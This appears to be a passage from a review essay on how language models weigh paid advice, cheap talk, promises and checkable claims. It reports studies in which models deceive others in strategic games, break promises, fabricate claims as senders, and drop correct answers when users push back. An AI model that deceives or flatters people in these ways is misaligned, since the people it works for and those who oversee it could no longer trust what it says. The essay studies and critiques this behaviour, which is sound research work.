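The commission lowers the listener's belief that the card is good by 0.09 when a friend recommends it and by 0.23 when a stranger does, because money is less likely to sway a benevolent speaker. Oktar and colleagues call the effect of the commission "explaining away". The money is enough to explain the recommendation, so the recommendation is weaker evidence that the card is good. In the same way, learning that a sprinkler was on makes a wet window weaker evidence of rain.

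In this example, the paid stranger's praise should leave the belief at 0.50, because a commission is no evidence that the card is bad. Human volunteers did go below neutral for strangers, perhaps because they suspected the card was bad.

People's judgments otherwise follow the model closely. In *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025), the same three researchers asked 626 Americans to judge recommendations of credit cards, houses and medicines. The average ratings correlated with the model's predictions at 0.96, 0.94 and 0.99. (A correlation of 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no such relationship.) The correlation for individual people averaged only 0.60, because one person's answers are very noisy.

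A much cruder rule, benevolence minus incentive, explained people's answers about as well as the rational model did. To separate the two, the researchers gave another 555 people scenarios in which speaker and listener both gained, such as a referral bonus split equally between them. People trusted the advice more when the bonus was bigger, as the rational model predicts, whereas the crude rule predicts that they would trust it less.

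### Advice compared with an overheard answer

Wu and colleagues use a guessing game to test whether models distinguish a message meant to influence them from information they were not meant to have. Two players look at pictures of blue and yellow circles and estimate how many more are blue than yellow. Player 1 sees easy pictures, and Player 2 sees harder versions with the same answers. After making a guess, Player 2 sees either a number that Player 1 offers as advice, which may be made up, or Player 1's real answer, which Player 2 has "spied". Player 2 can then revise the guess.

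GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each played both roles, in 30 runs of 20 picture pairs per condition. Both models moved significantly less towards advice than towards a spied answer. They also moved further when the players shared a reward than when they competed for one, and this difference was larger than in people. The result held when Wu and colleagues varied the shapes and colours.

This is a basic test because a model only has to act on the instructions it has just read, which state outright that advice need not be honest and that spying always reveals the true guess.

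Asking the models to reason step by step before revising made them move further towards Player 1 in every condition. They moved more than 60% of the way in three of four cases, while people in the original version of the game moved about 34% of the way towards advice and 37% towards a spied answer. Wu and colleagues suggest that writing out the reasoning can increase trust in information from others, though they did not isolate the cause.

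The larger shifts may instead come from Player 2's instructions, which mention that Player 1 saw a simpler picture. A model that spells out its situation is more likely to use that fact. The models had good reason to defer, since their own first guesses were right only 16% to 43% of the time, compared with 55% for people. The game has no Bayesian answer for how far Player 2 should move, so the larger shifts could be either credulous or sensible.

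### Sixteen advisers with declared payments

The second experiment uses the credit card, house and medicine scenarios from the human study. In the credit card scenario, the adviser is a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, and earns $0, $10, $100 or $1,000 if the listener signs up. Doctors receive up to $10,000 from a drug company, and estate agents earn a commission of 1% to 20%. Each scenario has sixteen combinations of adviser and payment.

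For each combination, the language model rated the quality of the recommended option from 0 to 100. In separate conversations, it rated how much each adviser cared about the listener and how much each payment would matter to the adviser. Wu and colleagues put these two sets of ratings into the rational model and compared its predictions with the quality ratings. They ran most models 40 times in each scenario and prompt version, and GPT-4o 80 times. They ran the reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, only 10 times because of the cost.

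| Model | Correlation with people | Correlation with the rational model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.943 | 0.911 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.941 | 0.845 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.925 | 0.788 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.922 | 0.876 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.861 | 0.705 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.712 | 0.716 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.643 | 0.326 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.701 | 0.608 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.550 | 0.349 |
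| Gemma 3-4B | 0.266 | 0.288 |

The four large non-reasoning models clearly discounted paid advice, and discounted it less when it came from someone close. The small models did much worse. So did DeepSeek-R1, but mostly when a user described an offer and asked for its opinion. Its correlation with the rational model was then −0.141, so its ratings bore almost no relation to what the advisers' motives implied. The correlation was 0.793 when the prompt made it the customer for the same offer. Chatbots are usually asked for an opinion rather than cast as the customer, so the average understates the failure. Asking the non-reasoning models to think step by step made no significant difference here, so reasoning itself does not seem to have hurt the reasoning models.

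These correlations show that a model ranks advisers sensibly, but not that it adjusts its beliefs by the right amount. Suppose the rational answers for four advisers, the last of whom is a paid stranger, are 98, 89, 73 and 50. A model that answers 90, 88, 84 and 79 has a correlation of nearly 1 with the rational answers, even though its answer for the paid stranger is 29 points too high.

*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) describes a way to measure directly how much a seller's claim sways a model. An AI shopping agent chooses between products, one of which carries a claim such as "best-seller", and the experimenters raise that product's price until the agent picks it only half the time. The price increase is what the claim was worth to the agent, which should be nothing if any seller could make the claim for free.

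The test with sixteen advisers also can't show whether models infer rationally or follow a crude rule that payment makes advice worse. Both approaches give similar answers whenever the speaker's gain is unrelated to the listener's, as in all three scenarios here. A model that had learned only the crude rule would score well but would wrongly distrust a friend who offered to split a bonus. The guessing game is some evidence that the models don't rely only on the crude rule, since they trusted a partner more when the two players shared the reward.

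### Real advertisements

In the third experiment, Wu and colleagues took 300 random sponsorship messages from YouTube videos and used GPT-4o to remove the brand names, so that the models could not rely on product information from their training. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B then rated the product, the value of the deal to the YouTuber, and how much the YouTuber cared about viewers.

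The correlations with the rational model fell to between −0.011 and 0.190 across the three models and four versions of the prompt. GPT-4o averaged 0.04, compared with 0.91 for the sixteen advisers.

Wu and colleagues' main explanation is distraction. A sponsorship message contains jokes, product features and discount codes but doesn't state the fee, so the facts about motive are a small part of what the model reads. If so, longer messages should cause more trouble, and they found that the rational model fitted the shortest quarter of messages better than the longest quarter. When GPT-4o answered directly as the viewer, the correlation was 0.386 on the short messages and about zero on the long ones.

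That comparison is weaker than it looks. Six of its 24 correlations are zero to at least fourteen decimal places, which real ratings hardly ever produce. The most likely reason is that the fitted rational model predicted the same value for every advertisement in the group. If so, we can learn little about the language model from those zeros.

Several other things changed between the two experiments, and each could have lowered the correlation without any loss of vigilance:

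- All the YouTubers had a sponsor, so their incentives varied less than a range from $0 to $1,000. Correlations shrink when one of the causes barely varies.
- The models rated all sixteen advisers within one conversation, where the contrast between a friend with $0 and a stranger with $1,000 is hard to miss. They rated each advertisement in a fresh conversation.
- Each model rated each advertisement once per prompt, whereas most models had judged the advisers 40 times. Noise matters a good deal in such comparisons, as the drop from above 0.9 to 0.60 for individual people shows.
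- The messages describe the products, and a useful feature is a legitimate reason to rate a product highly. The rational model ignores it. Wu and colleagues accept that information about the speaker's competence may account for some of the gap.

The study also had no measure of how good the products were and no human ratings of the same advertisements, so people might have scored low too. The result is good evidence that the clear pattern from the sixteen advisers does not carry over to ordinary text, but it does not establish that the models were fooled.

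### How much a reminder about motives helps

If models overlook motives in a long text, reminding them to consider motives should help. Wu and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt that asked the model to consider why the channel was recommending the product and to pay attention to "their intentions and incentives". The correlation, averaged over the four versions of the prompt, rose from 0.04 to 0.21 for GPT-4o, from 0.11 to 0.23 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0.05 to 0.10 for Llama 3.3-70B. Eight of the twelve individual increases were statistically significant.

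Even at the best single correlation, 0.312, the rational model explained about 10% of the variation in GPT-4o's ratings (the square of the correlation). For the sixteen advisers, it explained about 83%.

The wording made a difference. With a sentence about whether the recommendation might be biased, GPT-4o's average was 0.12, and with one about what the speaker was trying to achieve, it was 0.06. The most effective sentence names the two quantities that the rational model uses, so some of its advantage may come from matching the scoring method. Still, it did more than make the models more suspicious overall, because lowering every rating by the same amount would have left the correlations unchanged.

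### Evidence from newer models

Wu and colleagues revised their paper in February 2026, but all the models in it date from 2024 or early 2025. In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) tested seven models: OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2, Llama 3.3 70B and three sizes of Ministral 3.

The test used questions that each model consistently got right and others that it consistently got wrong. A simulated user disagreed with the model's answer, pushing a wrong answer when the model was right and the right answer when it was wrong. The user gave no argument, only an assertion, a claim of expertise, repetition, or the name of a textbook that the model could not open. A vigilant model should change its answer more often when the user is right. Because the user's wording was the same in both cases, the model can do this only by checking the question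 again.

| Model | Gave way to a user who was wrong |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna and Luna Pro | At most 25% |
| Ministral 3 (3B, 8B, 14B) | 53–81% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96–100% |

Every model except the GPT-6 pair also accepted at least 79% of valid corrections, but these models accepted many invalid ones too. Basta and colleagues therefore measured a model's ability to tell right users from wrong ones separately from its overall readiness to give way. Their statistic, d′, is 0 for a model that gives way equally often to right and wrong users. The GPT-6 models scored between 1.5 and 1.8. A model with a d′ of 1.6 that gives way to 20% of wrong challenges would give way to about 78% of right ones. DeepSeek and the Ministral models scored below 0.9, and Llama gave way so often that its score means little.

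When the user named a textbook, five of the seven models became more likely to give way, and four of them became worse at telling whether the user was right, even though the textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong. More forceful wording did little to make the models give way, and it made the two GPT-6 models less likely to do so. By that measure, the GPT-6 models treated emphasis as cheap talk.

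Llama 3.3, which was tested in both studies, ranked paid and unpaid advisers much as people do, yet it dropped nearly every correct answer when a user objected. Rating a third party's advice is evidently a different skill from weighing a message addressed to the model. GPT-6 Luna Pro, the higher-reasoning version of its pair, did well, so the poor results of o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 should not be generalized to all reasoning models. However, the users in this experiment had no declared stake in the answer, so it doesn't show whether GPT-6 correctly discounts advice from someone who earns a commission.

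Basta and colleagues also tested a prompt that told models to change an answer only if the change survived a fresh check. When users claimed authority, the prompt cut how often Llama gave in to wrong users from 97% to 11%, but it also cut how often Llama accepted valid corrections from 99% to 38%. GPT-6 Luna changed its answers less often whether or not the user was right, and became no better at telling who was right. *Under the Influence* (2026) found that warning agents about manipulative advisers helped them less than giving them a fuller procedure for checking the advice.

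### Recognising a speaker who wants to help

A model can also be too vigilant and distrust a speaker with good intentions. In *Beyond Skepticism*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) address this with Adaptive Pedagogical Vigilance, a prompting method for language teaching. It asks a model to work out whether feedback is deliberate teaching, whether the teacher wants quick success or lasting understanding, and what the teacher gains. They report a correlation of 0.958 with human judgments, and of 0.29 to 0.35 with a rational model on real teaching material. They compare their method with the models Wu and colleagues used, from GPT-4o to Gemma 3-4B.

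The comparison is not credible as it stands. The task is about tutors recommending translations, but all thirty correlations for the ten comparison models match Wu and colleagues' results on credit cards, houses and medicines to the third decimal place. The sixteen figures for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on teaching material match their results on YouTube advertisements equally closely. Separate measurements on different tasks would not agree this closely, so the reported improvement has no sound baseline.

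The scoring is questionable too. When teacher and student shared a goal, models using the method with step-by-step reasoning shifted by 0.38 after deliberate feedback and by 0.71 after seeing the teacher's own translation by accident. Chen and colleagues count this gap as good vigilance. But a teacher who shares the student's goal has no reason to mislead, so a correction meant for the student should count for at least as much as an attempt seen by accident. On that view, the method made the models too sceptical of help.

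*They Infer What You Meant* (2026) suggests a different difficulty: models represent what a speaker intends more reliably than they act on it. Its experiments mainly used Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, with comparisons across six models. The finding would fit the partial success of the reminder about motives, since the reminder gave the models no new facts.

A model may also start from too kind a view of people. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) reports this tendency, based on a comparison of motive ratings from Gemma 4 12B and four Claude models with human ratings. If the tendency extends to paid advice, it could do much harm without lowering a model's score on Wu and colleagues' test, which takes the model's own view of each speaker as given. In the credit card example, a model that judged the paid stranger to be as benevolent as the friend could reason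 consistently and still arrive at 0.89 instead of 0.50.

### A motive to lie is not a cost of lying

When a speaker declares a commission, the listener learns why the speaker might lie. To recognise a costly signal, the listener also has to know what the speaker would lose by lying. In the sixteen-adviser experiment, the stranger keeps the $1,000 whether the card turns out to be good or bad, so the recommendation is cheap talk from someone with an obvious motive to lie.

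The recommendation in the worked example becomes a costly signal if the stranger has to return the commission when the card proves worse than the listener's present one. Recommending a worse card then earns the stranger nothing, while advising against it still gives 0.1, so the stranger recommends a worse card only 27% of the time. The listener's belief should rise to 0.79, compared with 0.73 for an unpaid stranger. A model that had learned only to distrust paid speakers would stay near 0.50. None of Wu and colleagues' experiments varies what a speaker would forfeit for a false recommendation, so a model could score well on them and still miss this difference entirely.

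## How do models treat free messages and claims they can check?

An adviser on commission speaks once, and the listener can only rate the advice. In a cheap talk game, the players also act, so researchers can check whether the sender's later choice matches its message and whether the receiver's choice depended on that message.

Experiments with people provide a benchmark for models. Cai and Wang tested the Crawford-Sobel game in a laboratory in 2006, as described by Hasani Balyani and colleagues. Senders revealed less as the two sides' interests diverged, as the theory predicts, but still revealed more than the most informative equilibrium allows. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lorè and Heydari, 2026) cites several later experiments in which senders also revealed more than theory predicts. Receivers vary more than senders. Some trust messages too much even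 though they know what the sender wants, while others give messages too little weight because they dislike risk or distrust people in general.

Part of the receivers' trust is warranted, because the senders are more truthful than theory predicts. A language model may have learned the same trust from human writing. That trust is warranted with another language model only if models are truthful too.

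### What free messages do to play

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small open models play four games for ten rounds each. In every round, each player chose either A, the cooperative action, or B. In half of the matches, the players first exchanged non-binding one-sentence messages.

Averaged over four models, four games and six ways of describing the situation, players changed their action between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% with them. Without messages, Qwen 2.5 7B and Granite 3.3 8B mostly flipped between A and B every round, even in a game where A scores more whatever the partner does. With messages, players also cooperated more and earned 0.40 to 1.04 more points per round, depending on the game. The maximum was 5.

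Messages might have made players switch less even if the players didn't believe them. To test this, the researchers replayed recorded games and changed only the latest message. For Qwen, the partner's real message cut expected switching by 12.9 percentage points compared with no message, but unrelated filler text also cut it by 7.4. For Falcon 3 7B, the filler reduced switching as much as the real message did, and for Gemma 2 9B and Granite, the real message made almost no difference. So some of the effect comes from having any extra text in the prompt. But content also mattered when the researchers labelled the filler as the partner's message, because all four models then switched more than with no message, and more than with the real message.

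The models' responses to messages also depended on the partner's last move. The researchers compared a selfish-sounding message with one about mutual benefit. For Gemma, changing the message shifted expected switching by 11.9 points in one direction if the partner had just played A, and by 24.3 points in the opposite direction if it had just played B. A good receiver should combine messages and actions in some way like this. But switching measures steadiness, so the experiment can't show whether the models gave the messages the right weight.

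Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Start Talking*, tested more directly whether receivers use a message. They let pairs of GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 or DeepSeek-V3 send each other ten numbers, with no agreed meaning, before a single decision. GPT-4o tended to repeat a number from the payoff table. In one game, a player with a cooperative personality often sent ten 3s, the reward for mutual cooperation, and a selfish one answered with ten 5s, the reward for exploiting a cooperator. The cooperative player then cooperated, and the selfish one defected.

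When the models had composed the numbers as messages, the receiver's action depended on them in 21 of the 60 combinations the researchers could test. About three would be expected by chance. When a random-number generator supplied the numbers, the receiver's action depended on them in none of 53 combinations.

Receivers were therefore sensitive to something in the numbers, but it may not have been a message, because the result was nearly the same (23 of 57) when the researchers had only asked the models for random numbers. The order of play could also explain the result. The second player saw the first player's numbers before writing its own and could echo them. The first player's action might then match the numbers it received only because both followed from the numbers it had sent.

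Random numbers could also change how models played. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, two cooperative copies of Mistral Large cooperated 59% of the time after seeing random numbers from an outside source and 95% of the time without them. A receiver that treated the numbers as uninformative, with a likelihood ratio of 1, would have played the same way in both cases.

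In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, talking in ordinary English made selfish pairs of GPT-4o cooperate more and selfish pairs of DeepSeek-V3 cooperate less. The GPT-4o pairs never cooperated without communicating, and cooperated 14% of the time after talking. The DeepSeek-V3 pairs cooperated 33% of the time after talking and 74% of the time under the other conditions. These changes are weak evidence of whether the players believed each other, because a selfish player does better by defecting in this game whether or not it believes its partner's promise.

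### How often models keep their word

To judge how reliable a model's promise is, a receiver needs to know the sender's instructions. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had copies of Gemma 3 12B play a prisoner's dilemma for 30 rounds, with a message after each decision. Each action had a 10% chance of being reversed, so a player could defect by accident. Copies told only to maximize their payoff broke 1.1% of their promises to cooperate. Copies told to be benevolent broke none, and copies told to deceive broke 84%.

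A deceptive copy's promise to cooperate was slight evidence that it would defect. These copies promised cooperation in 89% of the rounds in which they defected and 75% of those in which they cooperated, a likelihood ratio of 0.84 (0.75 divided by 0.89). The wording also did little to distinguish kept promises from broken ones. A classifier that read only the text scored 0.65 on this task, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it had only 25 cases of a deceptive copy that meant to cooperate.

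A receiver that does not know its partner's instructions has to average over the possibilities. If half the partners were deceptive and half neutral, and both kinds made promises equally often, partners would keep about 57% of their promises.

Messages made the neutral copies more forgiving. After both players had defected, a neutral copy returned to cooperation 9% of the time without messages and 22% with them. This is sensible among honest partners, since a message can explain an accident, but it can be harmful in a group. In one four-player game, someone had to clean, which earned nothing, to keep a shared resource productive. When one deceptive copy played with three neutral ones, messages raised the deceiver's earnings from 3.92 to 7.87 per round and lowered each neutral copy's from 2.03 to 1.21. The neutral copies may have believed the deceiver, but they may also have had no good way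 to punish it, because anyone who stops cleaning harms the whole group.

Models also mislead without being told to. In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) asked 18 models to choose between two options and then write a free message to the other player. Eleven of the models misstated their choice significantly more often when one player's gain was the other's loss than when nobody could win anything. Eleven also did so more often when the other player had yet to choose than when it was too late for a lie to matter.

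The highest rate of misstatement in the competitive game was about 50%. With two options, a statement that is wrong half the time gives the receiver no information about the choice, as theory predicts when interests are directly opposed. A receiver can therefore ask what a model would gain from being believed, as Farrell and Rabin do for people.

That question is less useful in a stag hunt. Across the 18 models, the sender misstated its choice in about 12% of stag-hunt trials. In 244 cases the sender named the risky cooperative option but had chosen the safe one, and in 66 it did the reverse. Aumann suspected such messages because a hunter who has chosen the safe option may still want the other to go for the stag. But in this version the safe option paid 10 whatever the other player did, so a sender who had chosen it gained nothing by misstating its choice, and a receiver who reasoned only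 from incentives would not have expected the false message.

A reminder that lying is morally wrong significantly reduced misstatements in eight models. GPT-4 Turbo stopped making them altogether, while Llama 3 70B still made them at a fairly high rate. Models that did better on separate reasoning tests were generally more selective about when to misstate, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.57 in three of the six comparisons. Most of these models date from 2024 or 2025. If better reasoning causes this selectivity, stronger models will lie less when lying is useless and more when it helps them, so a receiver will have to consider more carefully whether the sender would gain from lying.

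*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure, with nine models breaking public promises in 56.6% of scenarios. However, the researchers assigned these promises instead of letting the models make them. They told each model what it had announced, covering every possible announcement in six games, and asked what it would do. The prompt told the model to maximize its payout, and breaking the promise carried no penalty.

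Many of the announcements were ones that a payoff-maximizing player would never have made, such as saying it would give all its tokens to a common pool. Three of the games have two options and three have six. If every announcement and every game counts equally, a model that ignores its own announcement will break it by chance half the time in the two-option games and five sixths of the time in the six-option games, which averages 66.7%. GPT-5-mini broke its announcements 66.7% of the time with three, four and five players.

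The comparison for 56.6% is therefore 66.7%. The result shows that the promises the researchers assigned only weakly influenced most models, but not that the models set out to deceive in most scenarios. Shi and colleagues reach a similar view from the models' written reasoning, which in most cases showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise. The rate varied by model, from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. Models took 72.9% of the chances to gain by breaking a promise when this didn't harm the group, and 38.4% when it did.

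An announcement that someone else wrote for a model therefore gives a receiver weak evidence of what the model will do, and the payoffs are often a better guide. A promise the model wrote itself can be far more reliable, as it was for the neutral copies of Gemma.

### Exaggeration that a receiver can undo

A false statement can still be informative if the receiver knows how it departs from the truth. In the Crawford-Sobel game, a sender with a bias of 0.12 can credibly say only "low" or "high". Hasani Balyani and colleagues put eight models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in the sender's place. The models instead stated a precise number, the truth plus the bias, so they said 0.62 when the truth was 0.50.

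On a scale where 1 means the message reveals everything, the models' messages scored between 0.82 and 0.96 on average across the four positive biases. The most informative equilibrium would score between 0.18 and 0.53. Telling the models to maximize their own payoff, or to be honest, made almost no difference.

A receiver who knows this habit can subtract 0.12 and be almost exactly right. Subtraction would fail against a sender who anticipated it and exaggerated more, but these senders did not. A receiver who followed the equilibrium and used each number only to tell "low" from "high" would be too sceptical, with more than twice the average squared error of a receiver who took every number literally.

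The stronger models were able to send vague messages. When the researchers told them how many intervals the equilibrium has, GPT-5.5 stated a correct interval in 65% to 80% of its messages and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 84% to 99%. The four non-reasoning models rarely or never did. GPT-5.5 may have been following a familiar formula, since it almost never stated a correct interval when the researchers told it the wrong number of intervals.

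Being vague by using intervals would also have increased the sender's loss in 29 of 32 cases. The receiver was a statistical procedure that had learned from each model's own messages and could undo a constant exaggeration. The benchmark therefore doesn't show what the models would say to a receiver that vagueness could fool. No language model played the receiver, so we don't know whether one would have subtracted the 0.12.

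### When silence is suspicious

A receiver usually cannot check a promise before acting on it, but it can often check a fact. The basic theory of checkable claims goes back to 1981 papers by the economists Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman, in which a sender can hide a fact but cannot fake proof of it.

Suppose a used car is equally likely to be worth 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, and buyers pay what they expect it to be worth. Each seller can show an inspection report for free. If buyers assumed that a seller who showed no report had an average car, worth 2, sellers of 3s and 4s would show their reports. The remaining cars would be worth 1 on average, so sellers of 2s would show theirs too. That would leave the 0s and 1s, worth 0.5 on average, so sellers of 1s would also show theirs. Buyers can therefore conclude that a seller who shows no report has a 0. Economists call this process unravelling.

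Disclosure can stop early if proof is expensive. If showing the report costs 0.6, the seller of a 1 is left with 0.4. The seller will show it if buyers assume the worst of silence and pay 0, but not if buyers expect sellers of 1s to stay silent too and pay 0.5. Either expectation is self-fulfilling. If the report costs 1.2, the seller of a 1 never shows it.

| Proof | Who stays silent | What buyers should expect from silence |
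|---|---|---|
| Free | Sellers of 0s | 0 |
| Costs 0.6 | Sellers of 0s, or of 0s and 1s | 0 or 0.5 |
| Costs 1.2 | Sellers of 0s and 1s, or of 0s, 1s and 2s | 0.5 or 1 |
| Free, but 30% of sellers have none | Sellers of 0s and 1s, and everyone without proof | 1.28 |

*Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) states the general condition under which a cost prevents full disclosure. The cost has to be so large that some senders would rather let the receiver believe the worst than pay to prove otherwise. Even when full disclosure is possible, there may be other outcomes in which some senders stay silent.

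The last row of the table follows a 1985 argument by Ronald Dye. If some honest sellers have no report to show, silence is ambiguous, and a buyer who assumes the worst is too sceptical. How a model should interpret a missing document in an application therefore depends on how easy that document is to get.

### A game with a limited number of checks

Job applications, insurance claims and used-car listings mix facts readers can check with descriptions they can't. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) introduces MixTalk, a game built around this mixture.

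One model, the sender, sees 12 or 24 hidden attributes of a person, claim or car, each with a value from 0 to 4. Half are checkable, such as a car's service record, and half are not, such as its comfort. The sender decides which attributes to mention and what values to claim, and adds a short persuasive statement. The other model, the receiver, can check between two and eight of the checkable claims, depending on the version. Some checks are unreliable, and all cost something. The receiver then estimates every attribute, including those the sender left out.

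Both models know the rules, the prices and each other's incentives. They also know how attributes tend to go together, so a receiver can learn something about reliability from a complete service record. The scores are:

receiver's score = accuracy − cost of checks

sender's score = persuasion − cost of claims

On some attributes the sender gains if the receiver's estimate is exactly right, and on others if it is high. If a fully reliable check exposes any lie, the sender's persuasion falls to zero and the receiver gets the maximum score for accuracy.

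Whatever a sender pays to call a car comfortable is no evidence of comfort, because a liar would pay the same. A claim about the service record is different because the receiver can check it, and a liar who is caught loses everything it would have gained from the receiver. If a sender expects to gain 0.6 from persuasion and sees a 25% chance of a reliable check, lying about the record reduces its expected gain by 0.15, while telling the truth carries no such risk. A good receiver should therefore trust the checkable claim more, even when it does not check it.

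The researchers score the receiver's reading in several ways. Scepticism is the share of attributes, weighted by importance, on which the receiver's final estimate differs from the sender's claim. Paranoia is the part of that share where the claim was true. Pessimism is how far the receiver's estimates of attributes the sender left out fall below their usual values. Judgment is overall accuracy.

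These measures don't capture how much a receiver discounts a claim. A receiver that hears a claim of 4 and estimates 3 counts as just as sceptical as one that estimates 0. There is also no Bayesian answer to compare with, so the measures can show that a receiver disbelieved a true claim but not whether its disbelief was reasonable given the evidence it had.

### Which receivers did well

Five models played each role against one another in a tournament. The receivers' results in the 12-attribute games were:

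| Receiver | Judgment | Cost of checks | Score | Scepticism | Paranoia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.83 | 1.03 | −0.20 | 0.42 | 0.05 |

The models' scores differ widely, but their accuracy in judging claims differs little. GPT-4.1-mini came last because it spent so much on checks, yet it disbelieved fewer true claims than any other model. Mahmud and colleagues describe it as performing extremely poorly at strategic reasoning. That is a fair description of its spending, but it judged claims as accurately as the winner, GPT-5-mini, though it had paid for much more evidence.

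GPT-5-mini bought the fewest checks and relied on suspicion instead. About two fifths of the claims it disbelieved were true, compared with about a quarter for Grok and Gemini. This over-scepticism threw away good information, but it still scored better than buying more checks to be certain.

The judgment figures probably include the full marks that a receiver gets for exposing a single lie. The final score includes those marks, and for all five models it equals judgment minus the cost of checks to within about 0.01. A model could therefore raise its judgment figure by catching one false claim, even if it misread everything else.

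The receivers seem to have inferred little from a sender's silence about an attribute. Their average markdown for missing attributes was between 0.03 and 0.10 in the smaller games, and about zero for Kimi, Gemini and GPT-4.1-mini in the larger ones. This looks too trusting by the logic of unravelling, but it may not be, because claims cost money and a sender might leave out a good attribute to save the fee. The study does not report how good the missing attributes were.

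Mahmud and colleagues conclude that models that are good senders tend to be poor receivers, and vice versa. Kimi was one of the two best senders but a weak receiver, while Gemini was a good receiver but a weak sender. The pattern depends on leaving out GPT-4.1-mini, which was poor in both roles. With all five models included, the correlation between average sender and receiver scores is weakly positive. Five models are too few to establish a trade-off, and the best senders won by a small margin. Grok and Kimi, which both fabricated and exaggerated freely, averaged 0.52 as senders, against 0.46 for GPT-4.1-mini, which didn't lie about any attribute.

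### Giving a receiver a summary of good play

Mahmud and colleagues then tried to improve Grok as a receiver without retraining it. For each message in the tournament, they found the receiver that had scored best. They used these cases to calculate how often the best receivers checked each kind of claim and how much they spent. They added these figures to Grok's prompt, along with a spending limit 25% above the average.

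Grok's average score rose by 0.8% in the smaller games and 6.5% in the larger ones. Its largest average shortfall against any one sender, relative to the best receiver on the same messages, fell by 5% in the smaller games and 24% in the larger ones. Most of the gain came from Grok learning to spend less on checking, by 3% in the smaller games and 19% in the larger ones. Its judgment of claims didn't get worse, but there's no sign that it improved.

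The test also reused the senders' original messages, so the senders could not adapt to the receiver. Senders that adapted could lie about the claims the receiver had stopped checking, which might shrink the gain.

### Changing what the receiver can check

Mahmud and colleagues reran the game under two other sets of rules to see how much credibility matters. In the cheap-talk version, claims were free and the receiver could not check them. In the disclosure version, the receiver saw the true value of anything the sender chose to mention.

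The sender behaved much as theory predicts. With cheap talk, it fabricated and exaggerated far more. Under disclosure, it mostly stopped fabricating and left out unfavourable attributes instead. The receiver's judgment was best under disclosure, worse in the ordinary game and worst with cheap talk. As claims became less credible, the receiver disbelieved more true ones and rated missing attributes even lower.

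The second change goes against the theory of disclosure, in which silence is most suspicious when proof is easiest. The receiver judged missing attributes more harshly when proof became unavailable, and it may have been treating the sender as generally untrustworthy. There is again an innocent explanation, because under disclosure the sender paid a fee for each claim, which gave it a reason to leave things out, and free claims removed that reason.

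All of these comparisons come from one pair, with Grok as the sender and GPT-5-mini as the receiver. Grok was one of the two strongest senders in the tournament, and GPT-5-mini had the highest paranoia of the five receivers. The growing distrust might be specific to GPT-5-mini. Gemini or GPT-4.1-mini, which doubted fewer true claims in the ordinary game, might have become credulous when they could no longer check anything.

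Another difficulty is that every rule change altered both the messages Grok wrote and the evidence GPT-5-mini had, and running more pairs would not fix this. GPT-5-mini could judge less accurately just because it faced more lies and had fewer ways to catch them, even if it read each message as well as anyone could.

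## How can a test show that a model reads a signal's cost?

To avoid MixTalk's difficulty, a test of whether a model reads cost has to keep the message the same, change only what it costs the sender, and ask the model how likely the sender is to follow through.

A search of work published up to early December 2026 found no experiment that shows whether a language model reads a signal's cost, and none that repeated an audience-cost survey, such as Tomz's, with models as respondents. The search may have missed some, but every study it found leaves out a necessary part of such a test. Wu and colleagues, for instance, varied what a speaker would gain from a recommendation but not what a false one would cost the speaker.

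### The nearest experiments

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing this. In its simulated marketplace, copies of GPT-4o played ten sellers and ten buyers for ten rounds. A high-quality item cost $4 to make, sold for $8 and was worth $12 to the buyer. A low-quality item cost $2, sold for $3 and was worth $4. Buyers saw only the quality the seller advertised, so a seller could pass off a low-quality item as a high-quality one and make $6 instead of $4.

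In some markets, a seller could also back a claim with a warrant by putting $8 in escrow for each item advertised as high quality. The seller lost the money if the claim was false and the buyer challenged it. The warrant cost an honest seller nothing, but it turned a $6 profit on a challenged lie into a $2 loss. The warrant was therefore a tied-hands signal, while the same claim without one was cheap talk. Lei and colleagues show that in one equilibrium, buyers accept high-quality claims only with a warrant.

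When warrants were available, sales of falsely advertised items fell from 46 to 14 per run and total sales rose from 357 to 462. Total sales rose because sellers listed more goods, not because buyers took the warrant as a sign of credibility, as Lei and colleagues suggest. Buyers bought every item on sale in every market, with or without a warrant. They had $600 between them each round, and even in the busier markets the goods on sale in an average round cost less than $370 in total.

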